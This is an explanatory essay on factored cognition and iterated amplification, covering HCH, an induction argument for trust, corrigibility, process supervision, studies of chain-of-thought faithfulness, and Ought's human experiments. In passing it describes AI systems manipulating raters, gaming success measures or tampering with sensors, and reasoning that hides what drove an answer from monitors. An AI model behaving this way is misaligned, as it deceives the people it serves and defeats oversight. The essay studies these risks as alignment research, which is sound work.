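# Can factored cognition that starts from endorsed reasoning be made generally trustworthy?

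## What factored cognition is and what trusting it would require

Factored cognition is a way of answering a hard question by splitting it into many small, mostly independent questions, giving each to a separate worker, and assembling the answers. A worker can be a person or a single call to an AI model, and sees little of the problem beyond its own part. *Factored Cognition*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes it as an approach to artificial intelligence and links it to iterated amplification, a research programme that Paul Christiano developed in the 2010s.

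The programme starts from a problem of supervision. Training a model requires some way to score its work. In Go the rules determine the score, and a person can score labels for photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks where neither method works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or understand enough to judge whether a machine did them well. Developers then tend to use a substitute that is easy to measure, and a model that optimises the substitute hard enough can go badly wrong. A model trained to maximise user satisfaction, for instance, may learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

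Factored cognition offers a different source of feedback, the joint answer of a group whose members each do something a person can follow. It is appealing for safety because the first workers can be people, or models that imitate people, who use endorsed reasoning. Reasoning is endorsed when a careful person understands the steps and would still approve of them after seeing how they work. Nobody has settled whether trust in the small steps carries over to a large system built from them, and from there to the faster models that learn from it.

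### Amplification and distillation

Amplification means combining many calls to a weaker reasoner into a slower, more capable system. Christiano and colleagues write H for a human expert, X for a model, and Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. To answer a question, H thinks of a helpful subquestion, reads X's answer to it, and then asks another. After a fixed number of rounds, H writes the final answer. The copies of X can work one after another, and the process can be inefficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one.

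Distillation means training a faster model to reproduce the amplified system's answers, or to act in ways that the amplified system would approve of. In the 2018 set-up, X is the model being trained. At first X answers at random and can't help H, so it can learn to answer only the few questions that H can answer alone. Once X has learned those, H can use its help to answer slightly harder questions. X then learns to answer these too, and the process repeats, with the amplified system staying ahead of X as X improves.

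One of the paper's test tasks shows the loop at its simplest. Take a fixed way of shuffling 64 items, call it σ, and ask where item x ends up after k shuffles, written σᵏ(x). For an even number of shuffles the rule for splitting the question is σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). To find where x lands after 40 shuffles, ask where it lands after 20, then ask where an item in that place lands after 20 more. A model that has learned the answers for 20 can therefore supply training answers for 40, although nobody ever gave it one. (A hand-written program played the part of H here, so the experiment bears on the training loop and leaves open whether people can split real tasks.)

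AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman play at Go in 2017 without using records of human games, relies on the same alternation. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a search of 1,600 steps, guided by the network, finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then teaches the network to predict the result of the search directly. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, presents this as a proof of concept for his own programme. He cautions that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned, by which he means trying to do what its operators want, but that letting a well-intentioned reasoner think for longer might.

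Go also differs from most questions in that every game produces a result, which corrects the network if its judgments have drifted from reality. OpenAI says that AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces a training signal that already exists, while iterated amplification has to build one. The 2018 set-up defines a good answer only implicitly, through how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies, and if H does this badly, nothing else in the loop will correct it.

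### A drug-trial report, 1,111 workers

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a 600-page report on a drug trial supports the claim that the drug is safe. No worker reads the whole report. One worker receives the question and splits it into ten, each of the ten goes to another worker who splits it again, and so on for three levels. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 workers, of whom the thousand at the bottom answer directly from a page or a table. One path through the tree might run like this:

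- Does the report support the claim that the drug is safe?
- Did patients who left the trial early leave because the drug had harmed them?
- How many patients in the drug group left between week 4 and week 12, and for what recorded reasons?
- What reason for leaving stands on the form on page 212?

Ought, a non-profit research group that studied factored cognition, described the mechanics in a 2018 talk. Each worker has a workspace with a question, a scratchpad for notes, and a budget to divide among subquestions. Workers have little time, such as 15 minutes, and communicate with one another only through questions and answers. These limits are meant to keep workers from building up private understanding that an overseer could not inspect. A 600-page report will not fit inside a question, so workers pass pointers, which are references that a later worker can open when needed.

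Workers then pass their answers up to whoever asked the question. The worker who asked about early departures reads ten short replies and never sees a withdrawal form, and the worker at the top also decides from ten replies. Some of these decisions require value judgements, such as how much liver damage is acceptable in a drug for a disease that is otherwise fatal. Christiano and colleagues face the same difficulty in their example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system, where somebody has to decide what risks to accept. They hope the model will learn to make such judgements as it learns the skill.

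If the tree grows without limit, it becomes what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had the machine. The person can therefore consult a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, without end. Nobody can build this, since even a tree ten levels deep, with ten subquestions per question, needs more than 11 billion workers. HCH serves as a standard to aim at. Christiano proposed it as the best precise description he had of what a person would conclude with unlimited help, though he acknowledged that it had many problems.

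Distillation makes the deep trees practical. If a model has learned to answer as one worker would, a person with ten calls to it does the work of 11 workers. A new model trained on those results lets a person with ten calls do the work of 111, and one more round gives the full 1,111. Answering a question never takes more than one person and ten calls, although the imitated group grows roughly tenfold each round. The arithmetic assumes that training loses nothing, but in the 2018 experiments the model was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was copying.

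Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. The model does not contain that team, because the tree only produces training data, and the model is free to learn shortcuts that deal with a question as a whole. They count this as an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient. It also complicates trust, because the model may not reach its own answers through endorsed steps, even though the answers it learned from were produced that way.

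### The argument by induction

The case for trusting such a system has the form of a mathematical induction. Write A₀ for the starting reasoner and Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(Aₙ)) for the model that comes out of each further round. The argument is then:

1. A₀ is trustworthy.
2. If a reasoner is trustworthy, so is the system that amplification builds from many calls to it.
3. If an amplified system is trustworthy, so is the model that distillation produces from it.
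4. Therefore every Aₙ is trustworthy, however capable it has become.

The argument is valid, so any doubt has to be about its premises. A builder has to make premise 1 true by choosing a suitable starting reasoner, and premise 3 true by training the faster model well. Premise 2 takes the most work because the builder has to split tasks without losing what matters, limit random errors, guard against misleading inputs, and check that the whole system behaves as well as its members. Tests on a finished system cannot prove that any premise holds in every round, but they can reveal a round in which one failed.

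The argument also needs "trustworthy" to mean the same thing throughout, and the induction fails if it means only good behaviour, which is the obvious reading. A weak model may behave well only because it lacks the power to do harm or has never thought of certain plans, in which case its record is no evidence about how a stronger successor will behave. When a critic pressed him on this, Christiano confirmed that he has a far more demanding property in mind. The system must avoid harmful actions, and it must also judge a more capable successor's decisions in a way that preserves this same property, including the capacity to pass it on. That property does carry over from each round to the next, but it is much less obvious that any person or model has it to start with.

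Christiano's candidate is corrigibility. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls a system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed and remain in effective control. Other writers often use the word more narrowly, for a machine that respects its off switch. He thinks corrigibility is a forgiving target because an AI needs only a rough picture of what its overseer wants to predict that the overseer would want errors in that picture fixed. A corrigible AI will therefore try to build successors that follow the overseer's actual preferences, instead of passing its errors on to them, and small errors will shrink over the rounds. For this reason he decided that the induction should preserve corrigibility. He had earlier spoken of systems being "benign", meaning that they optimise in accordance with the overseer's preferences.

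This is a fairly persuasive answer to gradual drift, but less so to a sudden break. Christiano grants that a system that learns to reason corrigibly can fail where its learning fails, and that learned corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against such failures. Small chances of a break also add up over many rounds. If each round independently had a 99.9% chance of preserving corrigibility, corrigibility would have about a 90% chance of surviving 100 rounds and about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. Shorter steps make it easier for each system to assess its successor, but more of them are needed.

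*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 essay that looks back on the programme, separates its aim from its method. The aim is to build systems that do only what their human supervisors would want, and the method is the repeated amplification and distillation that Christiano proposed. A person can accept the aim and doubt the method. If premise 2 or 3 failed, the method would fail too, but that would not show that corrigible systems are impossible.

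### What "generally trustworthy" has to cover

Chi Nguyen's summary of the programme, written in 2019 and published in 2020, describes the goal as an amplification process "we can generally trust". She considers factored cognition a strong contender because it starts from reasoning that people understand and endorse. She expects even a generally good way of doing it to keep some weaknesses, which could have catastrophic consequences. Christiano reviewed only the first third to half of her document, and this passage comes after his last comment, so he has not vouched for her reading of the programme here.

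Nguyen wrote that the programme looks for a design that makes no catastrophic mistakes, but Christiano replied that it aims only to avoid intentional catastrophic actions. In the drug example, a tree that misses liver damage because none of its 1,111 workers asked about livers has made a mistake. If the tree found the damage but left it out because something in it was working towards the drug's approval, that would be an intentional action against the regulator, and only this case falls within Christiano's aim. For honest mistakes, he relies on people to make a well-meaning system more competent, or to decline to use it where its errors would be catastrophic.

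That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but it helps the regulator less, because the patients suffer the same harm in both cases. Someone deciding whether to rely on a factored system needs a broader standard, which consists of four tests.

1. The system has enough ability. There must be some way of splitting the question that leads to the right answer. Christiano's hope here is universality, the property that enough copies of a reasoner, suitably organised, could reach any answer that matters.
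2. Random failures are rare. A worker who is nearly always right still slips occasionally, and a tree of 1,111 workers gives a slip 1,111 chances to happen. Reliability amplification, which uses voting and cross-checking, is the proposed remedy.
3. Few inputs make the system behave badly, and they are hard to find. An appendix might contain a passage so worded that every worker who reads it reports no harm. Voting is useless against this, because all the voters read the same passage. Security amplification tries to make such inputs harder to find by limiting what each worker sees.
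4. The whole has no harmful aim that is absent from the parts. Imagine that one worker turns the question of safety into "Which of these deaths could have another cause?" The workers below then explain away death after death, competently and in good faith, with no idea what their answers are for.

Endorsed reasoning helps most visibly with the last of these, and even there its help is limited. Ought argued that a bad outcome in a system built this way would have to come about through a sequence of steps that people endorse, which is a better starting point but "far from a guarantee".

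Meeting one test can also make another harder to meet. Having extra workers repeat and compare each answer takes time that could have gone into a deeper tree. A worker who sees only one line of the report is hard to mislead, but is also unlikely to notice that a blood value on page 90 explains a death on page 400.

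## Choosing a starting reasoner that people understand and endorse

Premise 1 of the induction requires a trustworthy starting reasoner. Amplification has no outside score that could correct a bad starting reasoner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent critic of Christiano's programme, illustrated this in 2018 with an example from Go.

### A Go-playing network without a score

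Suppose a neural network plays Go by repeatedly feeding its internal state back into itself, and its moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. An engineer tries to amplify it by training a second network to jump straight to the state the original reaches after 100 passes. She then runs the original for 200 more passes from that state and trains another network to jump to the resulting state. Because the original was built to win, she expects its successors to keep playing to win and to get better each time.

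The scheme fails if running the network longer stops improving its judgement. Suppose the network rates a group of stones as safe when a strong opponent could capture it. If the mistake survives 100 passes, it may also survive 300, and every successor will then copy it. In AlphaGo Zero, lost games would correct such a mistake, but this scheme doesn't use wins and losses, so its only standard is the judgement the network reaches after a long run. That judgement may settle on one opinion or keep shifting among several, and all of them could be wrong. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only to the extent that the starting reasoner could already become very good, given enough time.

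Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he expects people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person has only a short time. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether people would converge in this way, and the Go example can't settle that, since Yudkowsky stipulated that his network stops improving. People can check a proof, look for a counterexample, or stop using a method that has failed them before. It is easier to believe that they would converge on arithmetic than on values. Two careful regulators could think for years about how much liver damage is acceptable and still settle on different limits, though both answers could be good enough if either limit would be tolerable.

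The lack of a score is also part of the appeal, because a system can't learn to exploit a score it doesn't have. Amplification can only extend the judgement of the reasoner it starts from, which gives that reasoner's good intentions some chance of carrying over, but its limits carry over too.

One reason to start with reasoning that people endorse is that they can inspect how someone else split a question into smaller ones. If a worker splits the question of why patients left a drug trial into questions about dates and recorded reasons, a colleague can object that this leaves out the patients who never came back to fill in a form. Human reasoning also includes rules of thumb and sanity checks that nobody has managed to formalise. And people rarely look for bizarre solutions that satisfy the wording of a request but defeat its purpose, whereas a powerful search for high scores readily finds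 them.

### What it means to endorse reasoning

A person who says that they endorse a piece of reasoning might mean any of the following:

- They have read the answer and found no objection to it.
- They have looked at each step that led to the answer and approved of it.
- They fully understand how the method works, including what it tends to get wrong, and still approve of using it.

Suppose the tree of 1,111 workers concludes that the drug-trial report supports the claim of safety. The regulator reads a clear one-page answer and finds nothing wrong with it. This is little evidence that the answer is correct, because she hasn't opened the report and a false answer can be just as clear.

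She then goes through the steps. The form on page 212 gives the reason for leaving as "patient's own decision", and the worker who read it reported that. The worker one level up counted a departure as drug-related only if the form named a side effect, and found 4 such departures among 60. The regulator approves of both steps, since counting what the forms record is ordinary practice.

Later she learns that clinic staff wrote "own decision" on the form whenever a patient asked to leave, even if the patient asked because they felt ill. Now that she understands the method, she rejects it, although no worker misread a form or added up wrongly.

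Someone can also endorse a method but dislike its answer. A regulator who expected the drug to be dangerous might object when the workers conclude that it is safe, then withdraw the objection after studying how they reached that conclusion.

Premise 1 requires that people approve of the method after fully understanding it. A sufficiently persuasive system can get people to accept almost any answer, so the absence of objections is weak evidence about a strong system. Approval of each step is better evidence, but the reviewer has to be able to see what a step does as well as read what is written in it. Full understanding is the most demanding standard, and probably no reasoner capable of useful work meets it completely. Even a careful person can't explain how they recognise a face or hear that a sentence is ungrammatical. So a builder has to ask how close each candidate comes to being fully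 understood.

### A person, a written core or a language model

The most obvious candidate is a careful human. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, each person would work for at most one day, because training needs many examples and nobody could collect enough if each took a month. In a day, a worker can read up on trial statistics and catch some of their own mistakes. A worker held to the 15-minute limit in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* can do less, but their work is easier to inspect.

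A person already has common sense and values, so nobody has to write them down. Despite his doubts about the scheme, Yudkowsky was willing to call Christiano himself reasonably aligned. But people only partly understand their own thinking. Someone who learned French by hearing it may translate a sentence well without being able to say how, and Christiano accepts that such a skill may not break into pieces a reviewer could follow.

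Well-meaning workers also may not know which requests are dangerous. A decent person who has never thought about AI safety might ask for "the argument most likely to convince the regulator", and so start a search for what is persuasive instead of what is true. A team of safety researchers could write a manual on how to split questions, test how people apply it, and hire workers to follow it. The main reason for trust would then be the team's preparation, with the workers' good sense as a second safeguard.

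A more extreme version of this has no worker. Christiano has suggested that amplification could start from a small explicit "core" of reasoning, a table of questions that are each simple enough for a person to answer safely. Each entry gives either an answer or a list of subquestions with a short program for combining the replies. For the drug report, the entry "Did [symptom] occur more often in the drug group than in the placebo group?" would list two subquestions, one for the rate in each group, and a program to compare the rates. In one version of the idea, the table has 100 million entries. If a reasoner restricted to such questions is still universal, enough lookups in the table could produce reasoning of any sophistication.

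Christiano notes that if people are universal, some core must exist, since all the questions a person could put into words in a lifetime would form one. Finding a small core is much harder, and he thinks it requires a better understanding of intelligence. He expects it to look more like an automation of how people work out answers to philosophical questions than a list of settled answers. If amplification works well, he gave about a 50% chance that it will use an explicit core that people understand, and about 50% that it will use a messy core learned from people. He made this estimate in the 2010s, before large language models became the obvious starting point.

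An explicit core comes closest to something people could endorse with full understanding, because reviewers could read every entry and perhaps prove things about how the entries combine. But its designers have to foresee how reasoning can go wrong before the system runs. If a question misspells "liver failure" as "liver falure", a person still understands it, but a table may return nothing or the wrong entry. Designers can add misspelt versions of each question and many sanity checks, but these cover only the mistakes somebody thought of. An explicit core therefore loses much of the appeal of human reasoning, which can cope with problems nobody anticipated.

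A language model trained on human text is the candidate that builders can use now. It can answer thousands of small questions in the time a person needs for one, it has learned human concepts, and it can write out its reasoning in ordinary language. It resembles Christiano's messy core. But builders can read only what the model writes, and it produces that writing using billions of parameters set by training rather than by hand. Whether anyone can endorse such a reasoner depends first on how developers train it, and then on how well its written steps match its computation.

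### Supervising the process instead of the outcome

In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue for training understandable steps. Developers using outcome supervision adjust all the parts of a system to improve its final results, while those using process supervision judge each part by whether it does its own job well. Stuhlmüller and Byun observe that people often trust a result because of the process behind it. For example, engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan.

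Stuhlmüller and Byun's main example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks that each paper studied people similar to that person, that it was a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and that its risk of bias was acceptable. The reviewer then drops the papers that fail and summarises the rest, or relaxes the question if none remain. Each of these tasks is short enough for a person to demonstrate or correct. Stuhlmüller and Byun regard reducing long tasks to short, meaningful ones as the fundamental problem in building a process-based system, and they equate it with factored cognition.

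They give two reasons for preferring process to outcomes. Some outcomes, such as a vaccine's effects over several decades, come too late to learn from. A capable system may also game its measure of success, even by tampering with sensors or institutions. A developer who trained a drug-review system on outcomes would face both problems. Harm to patients, the true outcome, might take years to appear. The developer could instead measure the regulator's satisfaction with the review in minutes, but a false review can earn it if it is well written.

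Stuhlmüller and Byun largely concede the standard objection that outcome training works better. They write that a developer could almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system end to end. But end-to-end training changes what the parts do, until nobody can interpret them separately. Stuhlmüller and Byun cite MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi. One of its networks looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training adjusts all the networks together to earn high rewards, so this one need not represent the game in a way that people could read. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems replaced structured ones, and Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that nobody knew how to make the structured ones competitive again.

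Outcome training remains common. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers improve language models' reasoning by rewarding chains of steps that end in correct answers. But *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which supervising each step gave better results on mathematical problems than supervising only the final answer. The loss in performance from starting with endorsed reasoning therefore seems to depend on the task, and it may be small where people can reliably tell a good step from a bad one.

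Stuhlmüller and Byun also hoped that a process-based system could protect itself by having one of its parts reject any change that made the others harder to interpret, though they acknowledged that this works only under fairly narrow conditions. Their more practical hope was that accidents with early advanced systems would make the case for process-based systems obvious, and that developers would then switch to them for the most important uses if someone had already worked out how. That is a good reason to do the research, but the decision stays with developers, who would lose performance by switching. The approach has survived, and *Thoughts on process-based supervision* reports that since 2025 it has also been called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In MONA, a model optimises only its immediate step, and an overseer who looks further ahead decides whether to approve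 it.

### Do a language model's written steps count as understood?

Anyone who supervises a language model's steps by reading them assumes that the text reflects the computation. Researchers call the text a model writes before its answer a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it shows how the model arrived at the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this using a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A. In faithful reasoning, information flows along the path P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning, the model can also use a shortcut, P → A, and the chain of thought may look convincing even though the answer didn't depend on it. Faithfulness therefore requires the model to use the information in its chain of thought, as well as to write it down. A model that reads the withdrawal form on page 212 might discuss the recorded reason carefully, yet answer "no harm" because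 that was the usual answer in its training data.

To test for shortcuts, Young gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and added six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion that flatters the user's opinion. The models whose sizes are public have between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. Whenever a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Over 41,832 runs, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model, and how developers had trained a model predicted its rate better than its size did. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose work Young set out to extend, had found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

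The exact percentages deserve some caution, because Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and because a planted hint in a multiple-choice test is an artificial situation. More important for factored cognition, his keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but in only about 28.6% of the answers they then gave. In a tree of workers, the worker above normally sees only the answer, so an overseer would also have to read the notes to find out what had influenced it.

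Du and colleagues asked whether a reader can tell which steps mattered. They measured the importance of a step by rerunning the model. Let V(s) be the probability that the model reaches its original final answer when it continues from the text s, and let Q(s, a) be the same probability after step a has been added. The step's advantage is then

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

They estimated these probabilities from 50 fresh continuations at each step, and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it moved the probability by more than 0.1. In one geometry problem, a model wrote two very similar sentences about whether it had made an error. One left the probability unchanged, while the other led to a misplaced minus sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

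Judging a step's importance from the text alone was difficult. Only 1.8% of steps in the smallest model's answers were consequential. The best language model that Du and colleagues used as a judge without special training scored one-ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Training the judges on examples helped more on responses that ended in a wrong answer, where they reached roughly half of the achievable score, than on responses that ended in a right one, where they reached only 10–20%.

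These were small models of at most 8 billion parameters, and a step can have an advantage of zero and still be logically necessary if the model would nearly always have written something equivalent. A supervisor also mostly wants to know whether a step is correct, not whether it changed the outcome. So the results don't rule out process supervision, but they do mean that a person can approve every line of a correct-looking argument without knowing which lines, if any, produced the answer. When Du and colleagues gave a model moral dilemmas, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When they added a hint about the verdict, the figure fell to 15%, because the hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began.

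Splitting tasks may make this worse within each worker. Du and colleagues found consequential steps in fewer responses on easy problem sets than on hard ones, and they cite work by Emmons and colleagues (2025) suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Factored cognition makes every subtask as easy as possible, so a worker's notes may be least informative exactly where the method succeeds. (What one worker passes to another is a separate matter, since the other has nothing else to go on.)

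A language model's steps therefore meet the first two standards of endorsement more easily than the third. People can read the steps and often approve each one without objection, but they don't yet understand the method that produces them. That may be enough for some purposes. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help a monitor catch bad behaviour even when it doesn't match the computation exactly. Premise 1 requires more, because the unread part of the computation passes into every later round. Researchers have begun to compare the text directly with the model's internal states. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tests whether faithful and unfaithful reasoning leave different traces as information moves through the network's layers. These methods have to keep up with the models, and OpenAI's *Safety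 overview* (2026) states that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

A builder can limit how much depends on the unread part by having a person choose how to split the task. In the iron-supplement review, a person could fix the sequence of questions and use the model only to answer them, so that reviewers would at least understand the structure of the argument. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that this scales poorly, and that a system meant for many kinds of task would have to let the model choose the questions too.

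## Splitting hard tasks into small ones: the arguments and the experiments with people

Suitable subquestions have to exist, whether a person or a model chooses them. The factored cognition hypothesis is that any complex piece of thinking can be split, and its parts split again, until each part is easy and makes sense on its own. This goes well beyond ordinary teamwork. An engineer who designs brakes knows they are for a car, but a worker who helps solve a physics problem in this way need not know that the problem is about physics.

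Both the system's ability and trust in it depend on the hypothesis. Suppose one part of the drug review is hard to split, such as noticing that mild complaints scattered over 600 pages add up to a known disease. If the builder leaves this part out, the review will miss the disease. If she gives it to one expert for a month, or to a model trained only on results, nobody will check the most important reasoning in the review, and the good conduct of the other workers can't make up for that.

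### Statements and their explanations

Harth (2020), in *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, introduces a series of posts that state the hypothesis formally. An explanation of a statement s is a list of further statements s₁, …, sₙ, plus a last one, sₙ₊₁, which is the claim that s₁ to sₙ together imply s. Take an invented example from the drug trial:

- s: The drug made some patients leave the trial early.
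- s₁: In the drug group, 40 of 500 patients left because of side effects.
- s₂: In the placebo group, 10 of 500 did.
- s₃: s₁ and s₂ together imply s.

Anyone who rejects s has to reject at least one of the other three. The two counts may be easy to confirm, which would leave s₃ as the weak point. s₃ is true only if the drug was assigned at random, the clinics recorded departures the same way in both groups, and the gap is too large to be due to luck. Harth treats s₃ like any other statement, so a critic can also challenge it and ask for an explanation of it.

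The next ingredient is a particular person and a number d(s), which measures how hard it is for that person to verify s. (Verifying can be much harder than understanding. Most people understand the claim that there are infinitely many primes, but far fewer can prove it.) The scale is set so that 1 is the hardest statement the person can handle. Then define

D₀ = all statements s with d(s) ≤ 1,

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ, plus every statement that has an explanation consisting only of statements in Dₖ.

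D₀ contains what the person can check directly, D₁ adds what someone can explain to her in one step, and so on. The hypothesis is that, for a given person and class of questions, the correct answer to each question belongs to some Dₖ.

The same structure suggests why splitting might expose errors. True premises and a valid inference can't lead to a false conclusion, so every explanation of a false statement contains at least one false item. A critic can find a false item, ask for an explanation of it, and repeat this until the defender has to rely on a simple falsehood. This works only if the critic finds a false item each time and the judge recognises the simple falsehood at the end. Harth doubted that a human judge could always recognise it when the defender was far more intelligent.

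### Having an explanation and finding one

Harth distinguishes factored cognition, which uses a tree of workers, from debate, a related proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He does so because a correct answer can have a good explanation that no worker in the tree thinks of. In his idealised debate, one system gives an answer with an explanation, the other picks the item in the explanation it considers weakest, and the first explains that item. They repeat this until the first system stops, and the judge then has to verify the last item. Harth proves that if both systems are perfect players, an honest one can defend a correct answer exactly when the answer belongs to some Dₖ.

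No such theorem holds for the tree, because its workers don't know the answer in advance. The classic proof that there are infinitely many primes depends on asking whether you can use any finite list of primes to construct a prime that isn't on it. Readers can follow the proof easily once they have the question, but many would never think to ask it. Suppose a correct answer has a million possible explanations, only one of them easy to check, and a worker has time to look at a hundred chosen at random. A perfect debater would present the easy one, but the worker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

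Harth also argued that a short time limit costs more than it appears to. People ask better questions as they understand a problem better. In his simple model, each answered subquestion increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction c, so that after t subquestions it has grown by a factor of

f(t) = (1 + c)ᵗ.

If each answer increases a worker's understanding by c = 10% and she has time for 50 subquestions, her understanding grows about 117-fold. Someone who thinks alone for years has only a few seconds for each question and might gain a thousandth as much from it. The solo thinker still overtakes the worker after about 48,000 questions and then keeps learning. Adding workers can improve the answers each worker receives, but it doesn't give her time to ask more questions. Written answers also lose information, because the workers who answer her subquestions may discover something more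 important than what she asked about and never report it.

One remedy is for a worker to spend part of her budget asking "What is the best way to approach this problem?" and then pass the recommended approach to someone else. Harth thought this would help less than people hope, because the best next question usually depends on the answers to earlier ones, and choosing it may take most of the effort. He concluded that a tree would probably answer every question up to some level of difficulty and fail on harder ones.

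A reviewer of the series was unconvinced, because a large enough group could try vast numbers of approaches, most of them useless, and wouldn't have to think as one person does. A tree in which every worker consults two others has about 10³⁰ workers after 99 levels, and 99 rounds of amplification and distillation would imitate it if training were perfect. Harth had deliberately excluded exhaustive search, because a trained model can imitate an enormous tree only if it finds a way to get the same results with less computation. The reviewer's point therefore applies only where training can find such a shortcut. Experiments with small groups can't test this, but they can at least show where splitting tasks goes wrong.

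### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

In July 2018, Ought reported that it had run only informal trials, in each of which a single user built a whole tree of questions (Ought, 2018). These trials couldn't measure how much worse people do when each sees only part of the problem, because someone who writes every question remembers the whole problem. According to Stuhlmüller, Ought's early experiments were also small and relied on people who knew the research behind them.

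A relay experiment in the autumn of 2018 had separate people work on the same problem in turn. The organisers recruited 103 volunteer programmers and gave them problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. A typical problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player read the problem, worked for ten minutes, and left notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. New players then took over for ten minutes each until somebody produced an answer that the website accepted. A player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for a problem.

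The players spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. On one problem, a chain of 41 players made substantial progress but never got the right answer, because one line of code was wrong. By then the program was too complicated for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes. On another problem, the best answer was off by about one part in a hundred million. One participant recalled that in a few cases he needed all ten minutes just to read the problem and what earlier players had tried. He did his best work when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which he could do without understanding the rest.

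These results are weaker evidence against factored cognition than they seem, and the organisers themselves didn't think the experiment settled much. The 48 hours averaged 72 minutes for each of the 40 problems, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five players. The organisers had spread their volunteers too thinly to learn whether longer chains would have finished. The players were also inexperienced and had no shared method for splitting problems. Each player in the relay inherited the entire problem and had to decide which part to work on, while a worker in a tree receives one self-contained question. The participant's account suggests that this difference matters a good deal, since the relay worked best for him when it most resembled a tree.

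### Judging two experts from 650 characters

Ought (2019) then tested trees of isolated workers. At first, participants split a task, solved the parts and combined the results, but even moderately interesting tasks needed extremely large trees. In March 2019, Ought switched to splitting the evaluation of an answer someone else had produced. Checking a completed Sudoku is much faster than solving one, and if experts can give good answers, there is little reason to rebuild their work from small pieces.

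The new task began with a music review and a question about it, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. Two experts read the whole review. One answered honestly, and the other tried to make a false answer look plausible. A judge, who could read at most 650 characters in total, had to choose between their answers. She could ask the experts up to six questions. They again gave competing answers to each, and a different judge chose between those answers in the same way. Neither expert could lie about what the review said or where a quotation appeared in it.

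If every judge used all six questions, a tree with three levels below the top judge would need 259 judges. One tree ran for more than two months. In that time, 22 participants completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions, but the judge at the top still had no answer. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agreed on a single branch to argue over and accepted each other's answers everywhere else. This made trees small enough to finish, but the result now depended on the experts choosing the branch that mattered.

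Ought had expected players to discover good ways of asking questions as they competed. The players invented some tactics, but many relied on the rules of the game or the habits of music reviewers and would have been little use elsewhere. By October 2019, Ought hadn't shown that the method worked reliably, and had decided to have its own staff devise strategies and test them on single-layer trees.

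Having people judge answers instead of producing them greatly changes what success would prove. The experts supply the explanations, so judges avoid much of the difficulty Harth saw in finding them, but nobody examines the experts' own reasoning. Ought said it would like to use models trained end to end as experts, provided people could evaluate their output. In such a system, only the judges use endorsed reasoning, and they have to be good enough to catch bad answers from an expert nobody has reason to trust.

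### Judging one step of an argument about a film

Ought (2020) tested those judges in its most informative experiment with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. She then made the best case for the claim, using quotations that supported it directly or supported smaller claims that were supposed to imply it. Another expert chose quotations to rebut each step. Each judge saw one step, but never the review, and estimated how likely the step's claim was to be true, given the evidence shown or assuming that the smaller claims were true. The method accepted the original claim only if every step passed.

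The experiment collected 2,722 judgments on 51 arguments, 49 of which received at least four judgments on every step. Ought compared three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations. At depth 2, the argument had smaller claims between the main claim and the quotations, and about four steps on average. For each depth, Ought looked for the scoring rule that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true.

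| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

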